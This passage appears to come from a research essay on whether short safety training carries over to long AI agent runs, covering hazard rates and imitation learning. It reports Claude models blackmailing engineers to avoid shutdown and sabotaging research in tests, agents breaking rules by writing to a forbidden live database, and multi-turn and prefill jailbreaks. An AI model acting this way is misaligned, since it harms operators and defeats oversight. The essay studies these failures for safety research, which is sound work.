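They then trained networks on adding numbers of up to 16 digits, together with two related tasks that used numbers of up to 32 digits: adding digits without carrying, and marking where the carries fall. The networks could now add numbers longer than 16 digits. Practice at copying the first number did not help, so seeing long inputs was not enough. Results also varied noticeably between five runs that differed only in the network's random starting values, so the same data had led to different rules.

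Something similar happens with safety data. Li and colleagues trained five open models on 400 single-turn harmful requests, each paired with a safe reply and a bad one. They then tried seven kinds of attack that spread a harmful request over several turns. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attacks succeeded about 60% of the time before this training and 58.91% of the time after standard DPO. They succeeded 27.14% of the time after training with TRACE, which used the same examples but concentrated on the tokens that matter most for refusing or complying.

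Only part of that gain came from general caution. The TRACE model refused 17.23% of harmless prompts in a test of excessive refusal, up from 5.48% before training. With a milder setting, it refused 12.15% of them, and attacks succeeded 31.32% of the time. A model trained with a rival method, W-DOOR, refused nearly as many harmless prompts, 11.75%, but attacks on it succeeded 59.28% of the time. How far safe behaviour reached therefore depended heavily on the training method and not just on the 400 examples. The attack figures come from conversations with an attacker, so they are weak evidence about an agent that works for hundreds of steps without one.

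Anthropic found a similar difference between two of its models. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in tests that resembled its training scenarios. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which also did well on the blackmail tests. The models differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison between training methods, but it comes from models in use.

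### What might fill the gap

If the safety data don't determine how an agent behaves late in a run, something else must. Kutasov and colleagues considered what that might be when they investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid a shutdown. They had three possible explanations. The safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident. The behaviour might have spread from other training, such as training for capability. Or the safety training might not have covered these situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

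They now think the lack of coverage was largely responsible. On this hypothesis, the model treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go. Pretraining data contain a lot of science fiction, in which AIs often behave badly.

To test the idea, they gave Claude Sonnet 4 a scenario with an opportunity to sabotage cancer research, and varied the name of the AI system in it. The model misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, but significantly more often under other, randomly chosen names. They take this as a sign that safe behaviour is partly tied to the Claude character, and that the model becomes less safe when it detaches from that character.

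An AI system's name doesn't affect whether sabotaging cancer research is wrong. If changing the name makes sabotage more likely, the model has learned something like "behave well as Claude", which is the same kind of mistake as rule B. This is the most direct evidence so far that safety training can attach good behaviour to an irrelevant feature of the context. But the test changed the name, not the length of the context. One could also suppose that the Claude character fades as the context fills with test logs and looks less like a conversation. The name test gives no evidence about this, and many scaffolds restate who the agent is every time they call the model, which might prevent such fading.

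A second experiment suggests that pretraining matters. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AI systems that behave well, then gave it ordinary chat training. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less in the tests than a model trained without the stories. The stories were not about blackmail or the other test scenarios, so the improvement probably came from a change in the model's general predictions about how AI systems behave.

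Their case against the other two explanations is weaker. They point out that behaviour kept improving during further reinforcement learning. But the environments in that run targeted harmlessness, so the result provides little evidence about reinforcement learning on coding and other tasks.

That matters here because an agent whose safety training doesn't cover a situation could also fall back on its task training, which rewards finishing. After 300 steps of debugging, the coding agent may have very little safety training to draw on but a lot of practice at getting tests to pass. The two fallbacks would lead to different failures. An agent that falls back on science fiction might resist a shutdown or scheme against its operators. One that falls back on task training would do something more mundane, such as writing to the live database because that fixes the error.

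### The first few tokens of a reply

The effect of safety training can also weaken within a single reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that alignment can change a model's output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens. The paper's 2024 preprint uses versions of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 2 with and without alignment training. A model with this weakness has mostly learned to open with a refusal. If an attacker gets it past the opening, for instance by supplying the first words of a compliant answer, the training does much less to prevent the rest.

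Li and colleagues give a construction that shows why preference training permits this. Suppose a bad reply consists of an opening and a harmful continuation, and the original model produces the opening half the time. Training could cut that to 1% without changing how likely the continuation is once the opening is there. The training would look like a success because the whole bad reply would be 50 times less likely.

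How shallow the change is depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reports how strongly standard DPO and training in stages suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe replies. Between token positions 20 and 100, standard DPO scored 3.3 and training in stages scored 9.0, averaged over three models.

The comparison between the end of a reply and the end of a run is only an analogy. Late in a harmful reply, the model has already begun to comply, whereas the coding agent's history at step 300 may consist entirely of honest work. The distances are also very different, about a hundred tokens in the reply and 150,000 in the run.

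An agent starts a new output at every step, so a 400-step run has 400 openings. If safety training works mainly on openings, it could get 400 chances to work. It may also fail at most of them, because they come after an error message instead of a person's request. We can't tell which from measurements within a single reply. The preprint notes that safety may have kinds of depth other than token position.

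### Reasons to expect safe behaviour to carry over

The simplest reply is that a model can still behave correctly out of distribution. Nearly every text a language model processes is new to it, and it usually handles the text adequately. A driver who learned on short trips still stops at red lights on a long one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young consider a similar comparison with cars, which engineers can declare safe after relatively few tests. They answer that a car behaves much the same in other situations, while a language model does so many different things that nobody can assume this. That is a good reason to test models more widely, but it doesn't show that they will fail.

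There is also evidence that short training can carry over to longer tasks. The Qwen team's preference training on short texts improved answers about long ones, and Cai and colleagues found that pretraining helps more generally. They took copies of SmolLM-360M, a small language model, from different points in its pretraining and trained them on short addition and maze problems. Later copies did better on problems longer than those they had trained on. The model could barely do the addition task before this training, so pretraining on ordinary text and code had made a new skill easier to extend.

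Pretraining also includes long documents. Alibaba's long-context Qwen models trained on some texts longer than the coding agent's run. People in such texts mostly keep the same character. An accountant who is scrupulous in chapter 1 of a novel is usually still scrupulous in chapter 30, unless the plot is about her becoming dishonest. If safety training gives a model a scrupulous character, the model may have learned from pretraining that such a character lasts. Falling back on pretraining would then help with long runs, at least while the model stays in character.

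The arithmetic experiments suggest a limit to this. When Cai and colleagues varied the training lengths, skill transferred best if the related task was between half and twice as long as the main one. They think that with larger differences the network overfits to the difference in length, which amounts to learning rule B. Qwen's longest training texts were 32 times as long as its longest preference examples. A ratio from six-layer networks doing sums can't be applied directly to a large language model, but it is a reason not to assume that pretraining on long documents will automatically extend short safety training to long runs.

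Perhaps the strongest reply is that safety training works on a concept of harm that the model already has. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes experiments that insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through a reply and examine the model's internal state at that point. This state separated harmful text from harmless text more clearly deeper into the reply. If the model's recognition of harm also strengthens with context in agent trajectories, the concept should still be available at step 300.

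However, the signal was far weaker at the ordinary tokens of the reply, so a model may recognise that a text is harmful without this having much effect on the next word. A rule such as B could then limit when the model acts on the concept, even though the concept itself works at any length.

This reply also fits the finding that chat training improved Anthropic's agents, since a narrow rule about chats would not have helped them. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma made the model behave better in tests where it faced a dilemma itself and could act on it with tools.

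Li and colleagues work out when short training does limit the risk in a long conversation. Let B be the total probability of unsafe output that the original model would have at the dangerous points of the conversations the trained model meets. Let ρ be the share of B at points that match a training example with the same harmful intent, where training reduced unsafe output by a factor of at least e^Δ. Each match is imperfect, and comparing the long conversation with the short example can cost up to a factor e^ε for the trained model and again for the original one. Finally, L is any increase in unsafe output at the remaining points. The expected number of unsafe turns is then at most

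[1 − ρ(1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] × B + L

Suppose training makes unsafe output 20 times less likely on the short examples, and each of the two comparisons weakens this guarantee by a factor of 2. Unsafe output at matching points is then at least 5 times less likely than before. If matching points account for half of B and nothing gets worse elsewhere, the bound is 60% of B. Even perfect suppression on the training examples could only lower the bound to 50% of B, because training has no guaranteed effect on the other half.

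Under the formula, the answer to the dispute depends on ρ and ε, which Li and colleagues do not estimate. If an attacker spreads a harmful request over several messages, ρ could be high, because the training data may well contain the same request in a single message. For the coding agent, ρ is probably much lower, because the formula matches histories by the harmful intent expressed in them, and there is none in a history of failed tests and a tempting shortcut.

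### Observations that would favour each side

Several experiments could separate the two views.

| Experiment | Result that favours the argument | Result that favours the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Give a model the same decision after histories of 1,000, 10,000 and 150,000 tokens | It breaks the rule more often as the history grows, even when it can still restate the rule | It breaks the rule equally rarely at every length, or more often only when it can no longer restate it |
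| Train several copies on the same short safety data, changing only the random order | The copies behave alike in short tests and differently in long ones | The copies behave alike in both |
| Add a few long safety examples to the training data | Behaviour in long runs improves a lot, and behaviour in short tests stays the same | Little changes, because long runs were already safe |
| Repeat the name test with longer and longer contexts | The model behaves less and less like Claude, even under that name | The name Claude helps as much in long contexts as in short ones |

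A developer would also want to compare the coding agent's behaviour at step 1 with its behaviour at step 300. If the agent is as careless with the database at the start as it is later, the problem comes from the move from chat to tools rather than the length of the run, and longer training episodes would be an expensive way to fix it.

The first experiment in the table is the easiest to run, but it uses ready-made histories. If the agent passes, long contexts alone are probably not the problem. But the agent might still go wrong in a run where it has spent 299 steps building up its own reasons to touch the database.

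## How small failure rates add up over many steps

An agent is more likely to break a rule in a long run than in a short one even if its disposition never weakens, because a long run contains more decisions. Suppose the coding agent has the same probability p of breaking a safety rule at every step, given that it has broken none before. This p is its per-step failure rate, which statisticians call a hazard rate. The agent gets through one step safely with probability 1 − p and through n steps with probability (1 − p)^n, so it breaks a rule at least once with probability

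1 − (1 − p)^n

If an agent has an independent 0.1% chance of failing at each step, its chance of failing at least once is 0.1% over one step, 4.9% over 50 steps and 33% over 400. A developer who saw failures in 0.1% of one-step tests and 33% of 400-step runs might think the agent's safe disposition had weakened during the long runs, even though its failure rate per step stayed the same.

Steps in a real run affect each other, so the exact formula may not hold, but two limits still do. Li and colleagues point out that the probability of at least one unsafe reply is at most the sum of the probabilities at each turn, which here is n × p. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the risk is at least ε at every opportunity to break a rule, whatever happened earlier, the agent breaks one within n opportunities with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n.

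### Ten thousand tests without a failure

Suppose a model passes 10,000 independent short tests, each with one decision. Its failure rate could still be above zero. A model with failure rate p passes every test with probability (1 − p)^10,000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.0003. At any higher rate, the model would fail at least one test with probability above 95%, so 0.0003 is the upper limit at 95% confidence. Doctors use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advises surgeons who read of zero complications in n patients to assume that the risk could be as high as 3/n.

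At a rate of 0.0003 per decision, the agent breaks a rule in about 11% of runs with 400 decisions. Ten thousand tests without a failure are therefore compatible with violations in as many as one in nine runs of this length. To lower that upper limit to 1%, the developer would need about 120,000 tests without a failure.

This calculation also assumes that a decision at step 300 is no riskier than one in a short test. Running more short tests can't confirm this assumption.

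### A rate that rises during the run

Now suppose the agent's failure rate is 0.0001 per step for the first 50 steps and 0.001 per step after that. It gets through 400 steps safely with probability 0.9999^50 × 0.999^350, or about 70%, so it breaks a rule in about 30% of runs. A developer who watched only the first 50 steps would see violations in 0.5% of runs, and would predict about 4% for 400 steps if the rate stayed the same.

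| Failure rate per step | Runs with a violation by step 50 | Runs with a violation by step 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 throughout | 0.5% | 4% |
| 0.0003 throughout | 1.5% | 11% |
| 0.0001 up to step 50, then 0.001 | 0.5% | 30% |

All three agents break rules more times in long runs than in short ones, so a higher total doesn't show that an agent's disposition to follow rules has weakened. To tell whether it has, the developer needs to know the rate of rule-breaking at late steps.

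The failure rate can also fall during a run. If the agent's risk of breaking a rule were 1% at its first opportunity and 1%/k² at its kth, its total risk would never exceed 1.7%, however long it worked. Shen and colleagues show that an agent is certain to break a rule eventually if the lower limits on its risk at each opportunity add up to infinity, but the risks in this example have a finite sum.

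### What the formula leaves out

Most steps give an agent no chance to do harm. The coding agent can't damage the customer database by reading a test file, for example. Shen and colleagues therefore count safety-critical opportunities instead of turns. If only 20 of the 400 steps offer such an opportunity, a failure rate of 0.0003 per opportunity gives a 0.6% chance of at least one failure per run, instead of the 11% we get by counting every step.

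Failures may also cluster in certain jobs. Suppose 1% of jobs tempt the agent so strongly that it fails at a rate of 0.03 per step, and the other 99% don't tempt it at all. The average rate at the first step is again 0.0003, but only 1% of the 400-step runs go wrong, because the risk is concentrated in the same few jobs. By step 100, most of the tempting jobs have already gone wrong, and the average rate among the remaining runs is about a twentieth of what it was. A plot of the rate against the step number would fall steeply, even though the agent had not become safer on any job.

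There is some evidence that failures cluster in real systems. *SafetyDrift* (2026), which models agent runs as sequences of states that can end in a violation, finds sharp points of no return in some types of task and none in others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives each query i its own probability pᵢ of producing a bad output, so the risk of at least one bad output over n queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). A few queries often account for much of this risk.

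Jones and colleagues use this to forecast risk across many queries from a small test. They estimate how likely the model is to fail on each test query, including those it passes, and extrapolate from the ten riskiest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. A developer would learn more from this method than from a count of passes and failures, but it assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as queries in use, which may not hold for long agent runs.

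Agents sometimes correct themselves. The coding agent may plan a write to the live database at step 120 and drop the plan at step 121. If it catches nine such plans out of ten, p should include only the tenth. Correction may come too late once the agent has broken the rule. Shen and colleagues count a run as unsafe even if the agent later repairs the damage.

Runs that last 400 steps often involve harder jobs than runs that end after 50, so a higher rate at late steps in a company's logs may reflect the difficulty of the jobs rather than the length of the runs. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses standard tools to estimate how a rate changes over a run, calculating at each step the share of runs still going in which the event happens. A run that ends without the event counts as safe up to its last step and then drops out of the calculation. The event in that experiment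 was an agent making a claim that ended the episode, and episodes lasted at most 20 steps. The same calculation would work for safety violations, but it can adjust only for recorded differences between jobs.

### Ord's half-life for task success

The closest analysis of real data concerns whether agents finish their tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Doubling a task's length would then square the probability of success, so an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. This rate is per human minute, so it can't replace p in a formula that counts the agent's own steps.

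Ord's model predicts that the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered within the margin of error. He suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which an agent must complete, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

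In February 2026 he changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, cites a new analysis of METR's data that fits the probability of success on a task of length t with

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

where s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k = 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, the agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks succeeds 35% of the time on two-hour tasks.

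But METR's curve is drawn from different tasks, and a failure rate that falls across tasks need not fall within any of them. Ord noted in a footnote to his 2025 paper that mixing easy and hard tasks could make the rate appear to fall, as the tempting jobs did above. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a fitted k of 0.6 is compatible with any k from 0.6 upwards within each task, including values at which the failure rate rises.

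Zhao uses repeated runs to test whether the failure rate stays constant during a task. If it does, two separate attempts at a one-hour task both succeed as often as one attempt at a two-hour task of the same difficulty per minute. If the rate rises within a task, the two-hour attempt succeeds less often. None of the models in METR's data showed clear evidence of a falling rate. In the older of two data releases, the five strongest models all showed evidence of a rising rate. In the newer release, so did three of the five strong models that Zhao could test in the same way, but the evidence disappeared when he used only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

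This seriously challenges Ord's revised view, but it is only weak evidence that the failure rate rises. It still relies on the assumption that a two-hour task differs from a one-hour task only in length. The data would look the same if long tasks were harder per minute. Zhao concludes that researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used an artificial task to measure how errors add up over many steps. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Every turn was equally hard, and the larger models were nearly perfect on the first. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have a 50% chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake. The accuracy of the best model in this comparison, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50%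 within 15 turns.

The error rate therefore rose during the task. Some of the increase came from errors that led to further errors, but accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value even when the researchers replaced all earlier answers with correct ones. These models answered without reasoning first. Models that reasoned first were not affected by their earlier mistakes and could carry out far more steps.

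Safety may follow a different pattern from success. A coding agent can fix most of its bugs before it hands in the work, but it may be unable to undo a single write to the live database. It can also succeed because it broke a rule. METR's data are most informative about success rates near 50%, whereas a safety case depends on failure rates near zero. Ord notes that the new analysis estimates that the task length for 99% success is a twentieth of what METR's curve predicts, and that the data don't show which is right.

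### Putting the same decision at different steps

To test whether length raises the failure rate, a developer could face the coding agent with the same decision early and late in the same job:

1. Let the agent work on several hundred long migration jobs, and save its complete state, including its context, files and databases, just before steps 5, 50 and 400.
2. At each saved state, introduce the same problem. A test fails because of a bad customer record, and the quickest fix is to write to the live database, which the user has forbidden.
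3. Start many new runs from each saved state, let each continue for ten steps, and check the log for a write to the live database.
4. Repeat all this with a harmless control decision, such as whether to follow the user's rule for naming test files when breaking it would save the same amount of work.

If the agent increasingly breaks both rules, it is probably losing track of instructions in general. If it breaks only the database rule more often, the problem is more specific to safety.

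All three saved states should come from the same jobs. Otherwise, the early results would include easy jobs that end after 60 steps, while the late results would include only hard ones. The developer should separately report any jobs in which the agent broke a rule before step 400, because omitting them would make the agent look safer late in a run than it is. Since the agent wrote these histories itself, the experiment also covers the reasons it has built up along the way. OpenAI has replayed past runs for a related purpose.

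*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design, although it studies memory that builds up over many separate tasks. It shows why counting violations over time isn't enough. Its email agent worked through 1,867 messages from an Enron mailbox, all dating from the period before the company collapsed. Violations mounted up both with and without memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

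The researchers therefore saved the agent's memory at several points, gave it the same test requests at each, and compared every answer with one produced without memory. Violations caused by memory usually became more common as memory grew, but the increase was much smaller in a design that favoured recent material. Shuffling the order of the earlier tasks did not remove the trend. In a second set of tests, on agents that use tools, the rate rose in all seven combinations of model and platform. But these tests had only 20 requests per memory size, so GPT-5.4's violation rates of 10% on one platform and 30% on another represent two and six requests, respectively.

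Shen and colleagues hold the task and the rule fixed and vary the length of the conversation before the user returns to the task. GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely in 1.0% of cases with a short history and 12.4% of those with a long one. When the user repeated the rule on returning, the rate was 1.0% at both lengths. GPT-5.5 therefore seems to have lost track of the rule rather than become less inclined to follow it. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, the rate rose from 0% to 17.5% even when the user repeated the rule. The long histories had only about 6,000 tokens, which the coding agent uses in 12 steps, so these results are weak evidence about behaviour at step 400.

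A test at step 400 would have to be large. Suppose the agent writes to the live database in 1% of the runs that start from step 5. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2% at step 400, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. The usual approximation for the number of runs at each length is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01)²

or about 2,300. This assumes independent runs, but runs from the same saved state tend to turn out alike. If there are m runs per state and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the developer needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many. With 20 runs per state and a correlation of 0.05, that makes about 4,500 runs at each length, from some 225 jobs. Three lengths and two decisions bring the total to about 27,000. Somewhat fewer might do, because each job provides its own comparison between early and late steps. Starting more runs from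 the same states soon stops helping: by this formula, even an unlimited number would still require about 115 different jobs.

Detecting a rise from 0.01% to 0.02% would take about 235,000 independent runs at each length, so in practice the developer would have to test a decision tempting enough that the agent fails about 1% of the time. If that rate doubled with run length, the developer could reasonably suspect a similar rise in ordinary work, but the experiment would not have measured it.

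## Short training and long tasks in reinforcement learning and robotics

Roboticists had to deal with long tasks well before language model agents existed. Many robots learn by imitating an expert who performs the task. The robot learns to choose the action the expert would have chosen in each state, meaning the situation it faces at one step. The simplest form of imitation learning, behaviour cloning, treats the expert's demonstrations as ordinary training examples. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model is the same method, with the context as the state and the next token as the action.

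Small errors in imitation can grow into large ones over a long task. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces reports of this back to 1988, when imitation learning was new.

### How one mistake leads to more

Suppose a car learns to steer by copying an expert who always stays in the middle of the lane. If the car drifts to the edge of the road, it encounters a view that wasn't in any of the demonstrations. It is then more likely to steer wrongly again, which takes it further from the situations it was trained on.

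Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the learner's error rate, meaning the probability that it chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over all T steps of the expert's own runs. The argument then goes as follows:

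1. Start the learner and the expert in the same state and give them the same luck. Until they first disagree, they pass through the same states, so the error rate measured on the expert's states still applies.
2. Let εₜ be the learner's error rate on the expert's states at step t. The probability that the first disagreement comes at step t is at most εₜ.
3. After that disagreement, the learner may be in states the expert never showed it. In the worst case, it pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, which adds up to at most T.
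4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most T × (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T). The error rates average ε, so they add up to Tε.

Writing J for the expected total cost, this gives

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

One factor of T is there because more steps mean more chances to fail, as with the independent failures in the previous section. The other is there because each failure can spoil the rest of the run. With an error rate of 0.0005, the effect of length is:

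| Steps | Extra cost if each mistake spoils one step (Tε) | Bound if a mistake can spoil the rest of the run (T²ε) | Bound as a share of the highest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1% |
| 400 | 0.2 | 80 | 20% |

The cost reaches 80 only if all the errors fall on the first step, which gives the learner a 20% chance of ruining all 400 steps. If the error rate is the same at every step, the worst-case cost is about half that.

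Growth with the square of T can really happen, however. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example from 2006 in which the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

This formula would apply to a learner that has to write the same bit T times by copying its own last output. If it miscopies a 1 as a 0, it keeps writing 0 until it makes another error. At a constant error rate of 0.0005 per step, it writes about 0.1 wrong bits in 20 steps and about 35 in 400. The coding agent's note that the live database "is probably a test copy" could have the same effect, because later steps build on it.

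The squared factor of T matters less if the developer only wants to know whether the agent ever breaks a rule. Each run then counts as at most one failure, and the same argument gives an upper bound of Tε on the chance of a violation, or 20% over 400 steps. The second factor of T applies to how much damage follows the first violation.

### Labelling the states the learner reaches

One of Ross and Bagnell's own remedies was to train a separate policy for each step, in order, on the states that the earlier policies had reached. The coding agent would need 400 policies. Ross and colleagues proposed a more practical method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which trains only one:

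1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on these demonstrations.
2. The learner performs the task itself. For every state it reaches, the expert records what it would have done there.
3. The learner trains again on all the data collected so far.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 many times, the developer keeps the policy that did best in validation tests.

When the car drifts to the edge of the road, the expert now labels that view "steer left". In early rounds, the expert can also take some of the actions, so that the learner doesn't collect too many states it won't visit once it improves.

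To derive the guarantee, let ε be the learner's error rate on the states it reaches when it acts. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert acts for the rest. Letting the learner act for one more step adds to the total cost only if it disagrees with the expert at that step, and then by at most u. Extending the learner's part from 0 steps to T therefore adds at most uTε.

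This bound grows in proportion to T only if u stays the same as tasks get longer, which requires that an expert could recover from any mistake within a few steps. With an error rate of 0.0005 over 400 steps, the bound is 1 if u is 5. If a mistake can ruin the whole run, u is 400 and the bound is 80 again.

DAgger's error rate may also be higher than that of behaviour cloning, because one policy has to handle a wider range of states. The proof assumes a strongly convex training loss, meaning one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and the number of training rounds it requires grows at least roughly in proportion to T. In practice, Ross and colleagues found that DAgger did better than earlier methods in two video games, *Super Tux Kart* and *Super Mario Bros.*

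To train the coding agent this way, someone would have to write down the right action at each of the 400 steps in every run, which takes even more work than comparing whole runs. The value of u would also depend on the mistake. An expert could restore an overwritten table from a backup in a few steps, but could not take back customer data that the agent had sent to an outside server.

### When length adds no penalty

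Later work has shown that behaviour cloning need not get worse on long tasks. The T²ε argument assumes that the error rate per step stays fixed as the task gets longer. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead fix the number of demonstrations, n, each as long as the task, and ask how likely the learner is to depart from the expert anywhere in a run.

That probability is the same whether we follow the expert or the learner, because the two runs are identical up to the first disagreement. Moving from the expert's states to the learner's therefore adds no factor of T. For an expert that always acts the same way in a given state, the learner's expected shortfall in reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

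8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest possible total reward and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from. T does not appear. With a million possible policies, a δ of 5% and 14,000 demonstrations, the learner loses at most 1% of R, whether the task takes 20 steps or 400.

The result depends on several conditions:

- The learner must be able to match the expert exactly. If even the best available policy makes errors at a rate ε per step, the loss can again grow to about RTε.
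- It must train on the log loss, −log p(action | state), as language models do.
- The total reward R must not grow with the task. If the learner can earn up to 1 at every step, R equals T, and the loss grows in proportion to T.
- It must use the same parameters at every step, as transformers do, so that the number of possible policies doesn't grow with the task.
- The expert must be predictable. If its actions are partly random, the main part of the error falls with the square root of n instead of n, so the learner needs many more demonstrations.

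Foster and colleagues tested this on tasks of 50 to 500 steps. Length made little difference for a simulated walking figure. The learner did slightly better on longer tasks in the Atari game *BeamRider*, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more examples, but slightly worse in a simple driving game. A small transformer that had to close open brackets in the right order also did worse on longer strings. They attribute this to the task becoming more complex, which breaks the condition about the number of policies. Their evidence is that the weights of the expert's network, an indirect measure of complexity, grew with the length of the strings.

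These results support the use of long demonstrations but give little support for short ones, because the demonstrations in every theorem and experiment here are as long as the task. The T²ε bound assumes this too, since ε is an average over all T steps. A dataset of single-reply refusals has no step 300, so it can't be used to measure the error rate there. This means 80 isn't a reliable worst case for an agent whose safety training used only short examples.

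Foster and colleagues also prove that, under their conditions, asking the expert during training cannot beat behaviour cloning in general, though it can help a great deal in particular cases. In their two-step example, the expert's first action is very hard to copy, but a wrong first action is easy to correct. Behaviour cloning has to learn the difficult action, whereas DAgger can learn the correction from a few runs.

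### When errors grow exponentially

Robot actions, such as steering angles and forces, can often take any value in a range, which can make imitation much harder. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the imitator's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system, where small disturbances die out by themselves.

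They assume that the learner has only the demonstrations, cannot practise or ask questions, and does not know how the system responds to its actions. They also assume that the expert acts smoothly and predictably, and that the learner does too, apart from random noise that doesn't depend on the state.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's corrections steady its own system but would make the other swing more and more widely. The demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell the systems apart. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert. Any policy that imitates well enough therefore risks amplifying its own errors. If an error grew by 5% each step, it would be 2.7 times as large after 20 steps and about 300 million times as large after 400, unless it reached a physical limit.

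Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this kind. Errors built up quickly under ordinary behaviour cloning and less under a diffusion policy, which produces each action by refining random noise. They built up less still when the policy used action chunking, carrying out four or eight planned actions before observing the state again. The policy does not react to its own errors during a chunk, so a stable system has time to damp them. Over the whole simulation, though, errors stayed smaller with no control at all than with any of the learned policies.

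More varied demonstrations can also prevent the exponential growth. But in an unstable system, no method that learns only from watching an expert avoids it in every case. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* treats this as a reason to change how robots act and collect data, because a better learning algorithm would not be enough.

The exponential result does not apply to language models, because they choose from a finite list of tokens. Simchowitz and colleagues note that with discrete actions the error grows at most polynomially, as in T²ε.

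### What discounting and time limits hide

In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from rewards instead of demonstrations. Two common techniques can keep it from learning about the later part of a long task.

Discounting multiplies a reward that comes k steps later by γ^k, where γ is slightly less than 1. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the effective horizon.

| γ | Effective horizon | Weight of a harm 400 steps later |
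|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 1.8% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 67% |

Suppose the coding agent gains a reward of 1 by deleting a backup to free disk space, and 400 steps later the missing backup causes a loss of 50. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the loss counts as only 0.9, so training favours the deletion. With γ = 0.999, it counts as about 34, and training discourages the deletion.

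Discounting gives an action little credit for results that come much later. An agent can still learn at late steps, because an action at step 390 gets nearly full credit for what happens at step 391. The whole-run scoring described earlier uses no discount, so a late loss counts in full.

A time limit ends each training episode after a fixed number of steps. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) distinguishes limits that belong to the task from limits that exist only to make training manageable. If the task really ends after 200 steps, the agent should know how much time is left, since the best action may depend on it. Telling the agent the remaining time improved the results of PPO, a widely used training algorithm.

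If the task continues past the cut-off, treating the cut-off as the end misleads the agent. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step it stays upright, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. If it never falls, its future reward is worth 100 at any moment. An algorithm that counts no reward after step 200 values the same upright posture at 87 at the start of the episode and at 1 just before the cut-off.

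The paper's remedy, partial-episode bootstrapping, adds an estimate of the future reward at the point where an episode is cut off. With this change, Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, trained on episodes of 200 steps and learned to hop for at least a million steps (about two hours), which is 5,000 times the length of a training episode.

Short training's success here probably depends on the task. Hopping is repetitive, so the leg moves at step 900,000 much as it did at step 150, and the robot can choose its next movement from its current position and speed. The coding agent's task doesn't repeat in this way, and its context at step 300 contains a history that it could not have met in its first 20 steps. For a similar correction to work, the developer would need a good estimate of how safely the agent behaves after the cut-off, which short training doesn't measure.

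### Short trips and distant goals

*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies whether agents that learn to reach nearby goals can also reach distant ones. It connects this ability with planning invariance, which means that an agent performs as well with only the final goal as it does when a planner breaks the route into waypoints. If an agent heading for a distant goal acts as it would when heading for the first waypoint, then the long route is a series of short ones like those in training.

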